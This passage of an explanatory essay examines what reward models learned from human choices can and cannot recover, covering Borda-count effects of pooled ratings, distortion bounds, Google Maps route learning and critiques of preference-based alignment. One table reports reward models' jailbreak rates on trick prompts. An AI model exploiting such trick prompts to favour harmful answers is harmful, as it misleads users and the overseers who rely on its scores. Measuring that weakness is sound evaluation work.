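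Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their *Borda count* if raters compare all pairs equally often. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60 percent of the time. B beats A 40 percent of the time and always beats C, so its average is 70 percent and the reward model puts it first. Without C, which nobody ranks first, the reward model would put A ahead of B. Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60 percent falsely rated C above B, B's average would drop to 40 percent and A would win.

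A second theorem shows that no deterministic method can always rank answers by average utility, even with unlimited comparisons, because the comparisons don't contain enough information. Average utility isn't the only defensible goal, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also find that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers correctly by average utility if the hidden differences are independent and follow the same reasonably behaved distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition because the students disagree much more about that answer than about others.

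Their own method estimates a distribution of utilities for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on a well-known data set in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The rater's instructions were the hidden context. The *jailbreak rate* in the table is the share of trick prompts for which the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one.

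| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, judged by its low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In the last row, the researchers scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution, which penalises answers that one group of raters would hate. This roughly halved the jailbreak rate and reduced helpfulness slightly, without any record of which instructions each rater had followed. The method still depends on assumptions, because an even split between two answers is consistent with any amount of disagreement, and the method has to infer the disagreement from how each answer fares against others.

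Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility pooling can cost. In their model each user follows the logit rule with the same rationality parameter β, which is 1/τ here, and has utilities between 0 and 1. The *distortion* of a training method is the best attainable average utility divided by the average utility it delivers, in the worst case. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

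(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)),

which is about 2.5 at β = 5.

An adaptation of their proof shows where the loss comes from. Suppose 20 percent of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from any other answer. The remaining 80 percent get 0 from A and 0.1 from every other answer. At β = 5, the first group picks A over another answer 99 percent of the time, and the second group does so 38 percent of the time, so the pooled share is about 50 percent. Both groups are indifferent among the other answers, so every comparison in the data splits about evenly. Yet A's average utility is 0.20, while each other answer's is 0.08. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but the rate at which it picks A can't rise much above 99 percent.

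RLHF's distortion is higher than the minimum. It grows at least in proportion to β, with a constant about twice the minimum's, and can grow exponentially once a limit keeps the chatbot close to its reference model. The reward model fits the most frequently compared answers best, so if the limit rules those answers out, the chatbot must choose among answers whose estimated rewards are badly wrong. *Nash learning*, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture beats more than half the time, achieves the minimum in every case that Gölz and colleagues consider.

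These results assume that a utility of 1 means the same thing for every person. If users differ in how noisily they choose, even unlimited comparisons from each user would not put their utilities on a common scale, for the same reason that nobody could tell whether Ben liked A more than Ana did.

When the relevant groups are known, a developer can avoid some of the pooling by estimating a reward for each. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, did this for adults and children. They described each answer by eight features, such as helpfulness, length and topic. For each audience, they trained a classifier to tell example answers from the chatbot's own and used its score as the reward. Adding this step to ordinary training on the examples raised the win rate against the original chatbot from 79.0 to 85.8 percent, with gains for both audiences.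 The examples came from another language model, GPT-5.1, rather than people, and a third model judged the results. The classifier also changes as the chatbot improves, so its score doesn't describe a fixed set of values.

### How good is the situation itself?

For a single person making a series of choices, the free term is the state potential c(s). Her choices therefore may not show how good a situation is for her, just as the cyclist's choices did not show a dislike of rain.

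Suppose a hospital patient is in pain on some days and well on others, whatever she does. Each day she either listens to the radio or lies quietly, and she picks the radio 80 percent of the time on both kinds of day. An analyst who sets the reward for lying quietly at zero in every state recovers a reward of 1.386 for the radio, with or without pain. In his model, a painful day is as good as any other. A nursing robot that used this reward would never bring her a painkiller, however cheap. A reward that is 10 lower for everything she does on painful days explains her choices equally well, and a robot that used it would bring the drug.

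Setting the reward for lying quietly, the reference action, to zero in every state assumes that lying quietly in pain is as good as lying quietly in comfort. Nothing in her choices supports that assumption.

Choices that change the situation are more informative, but they mix two things together. Suppose a woman stays in her job on 99 days out of 100. If staying keeps her in the job for certain and leaving takes her out of it for certain, then at τ = 1

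log 99 = 4.6 = r(stay) − r(leave) + γ(V(job) − V(elsewhere)).

A worker who stays in her job may think it much better than anything she would find elsewhere, or she may think other jobs are just as good but be put off by the interviews and awkward conversations. Her job history fits both explanations, and a government deciding whether to help people change jobs needs to know which is right. Observing her in a second environment could distinguish them if her tastes stayed the same.

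This limit is serious for machines meant to help people. These machines often help by offering something the person could not do alone, such as relieving the patient's pain, and equivalent rewards lead to different advice about that kind of change.

### A reward that works without being unique

A machine that advises people on choices they already make is in a much better position. Barnes and colleagues, in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), acknowledge in a footnote that many rewards can produce the same routes, but they still estimate one. They compared the estimated reward, based on the 110 million trips mentioned at the start, with a baseline that added hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads to travel time. For driving, the share of recommended routes that exactly matched the route taken rose from 42.8 to 49.6 percent. This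 relative improvement is the lower end of the 16 to 24 percent range given at the start. The upper end is for mopeds and other two-wheelers.

Google's routing model doesn't discount, so adding a potential to the reward changes the total for every route between two places by the same amount, c(start) − c(destination). All equivalent rewards therefore rank the routes between any two places identically, and the lack of a unique reward does no harm. This also lets Google store one reward for each stretch of road and reuse it for every trip, whereas a learned policy would need separate probabilities for every destination.

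Barnes and colleagues concede that the reward they recover will include some things that don't reflect what travellers want. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The model corrected the mistake by learning a large positive reward for the gated stretch, which doesn't necessarily mean that travellers like the gate. The trips also came from people who had navigation switched on, so some of them were presumably following the app's earlier advice.

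Some researchers now use the same approach with language models as the experts. *rePIRL* (2026) infers a reward for each word or word fragment in an expert's written reasoning, partly so that developers can combine it with other rewards, such as one for brevity. As with a tuition subsidy, potentials don't change the policy that the combined reward produces, but the unknown scale does, because it determines how much brevity counts against everything else. A developer can adjust the weight on brevity until the results look right, but then the developer's judgement sets the scale.

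### Acting on many rewards at once

A machine could keep all the rewards that fit the observed choices, instead of picking one, and account for that uncertainty when it acts. Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others have argued for such machines. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject much of the usual framework, but they accept that this uncertainty may remove some of the dangerous incentives of a machine that maximises a fixed reward.

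Uncertainty about the patient's reward can give the nursing robot a reason to ask before acting. Suppose the robot assigns a 50% chance to a painful day lowering her reward by 10 and a 50% chance to it having no effect, and a painkiller lowers her reward by 1. Compared with doing nothing, bringing the drug without asking is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If the interruption lowers her reward by 0.2, asking first is worth 0.5 × (10 − 1) − 0.2 = 4.3, because the robot then brings the drug only if she needs it. If the robot were already certain of either reward, asking would interrupt her without changing what it did.

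But the robot could not have learned those even odds by watching her. If two rewards explain her choices equally well, their relative odds stay as the robot first set them, however long it watches. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) estimates a probability distribution over the rewards that could explain a language model's answers, and treats a wide distribution as a sign that the answers don't determine the reward. That warning is useful, but where rewards are exactly equivalent, the width comes entirely from the analyst's starting beliefs. Averaging over rewards also requires a common unit, since a candidate reward 100 times as large as the others will determine the result in nearly every case.

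So uncertainty helps mainly because it gives the machine a reason to seek other evidence. The robot can learn something from the patient's answer that it could not learn from her use of the radio. It still needs some account of how what people say relates to what is good for them, and people can be mistaken or polite in their answers too.

### Are choices the right evidence?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the problem starts with an earlier assumption, that values are preferences and that choices reveal them. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and from concepts such as health, honesty or beauty. A choice shows which option someone took but not why, so it is a poor guide to what they would want from an unfamiliar option.

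They also doubt that every pair of options has a ranking. One of their examples is a person deciding whether to stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security and no political freedom. She may find neither option better, without finding them equally good. If many people like her split evenly, the logit model assigns the two options the same value. A small bonus, say 100 euros towards the move, should sway someone who is indifferent, but it probably wouldn't sway her. The model can only fit that behaviour with a very high temperature.

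Preferences can also adapt to bad conditions, a point that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. Someone who has long gone without something may stop choosing it when it is available. Recovering her reward function exactly would not settle whether a machine should act on it. Economists have tried to repair preferences by leaving out choices made under addiction or by correcting for biases. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that each such repair needs a standard from outside the theory of preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current methods treat people's preferences as uniform and unchanging.

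Learning from choices also has advantages. Choices often require people to give something up, which makes them harder to fake than opinions, and relying on them limits how far an official or a company can substitute its own idea of a good life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still think reward learning suits narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people readily trade one consideration against another. Google Maps is a good example. For a general assistant, they propose aiming instead for a standard of a good assistant agreed on by the people it affects. They argue that RLHF already works this way to some extent, because raters mostly judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than what they want for their own lives.

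That seems a better description of what raters do, and it removes the need to infer a person's welfare from her choices. The statistical problems remain. A developer who asks raters which of two answers is more helpful still fits the Bradley–Terry model to their replies, so the reward level for each prompt is arbitrary, the scale depends on noise, and the model averages the judgements of raters who understand "helpful" differently. The raters in Siththaranjan and colleagues' test were already applying stated criteria, yet the ordinary reward model trained on their pooled judgements scored the harmful answer higher for a quarter of the trick prompts.
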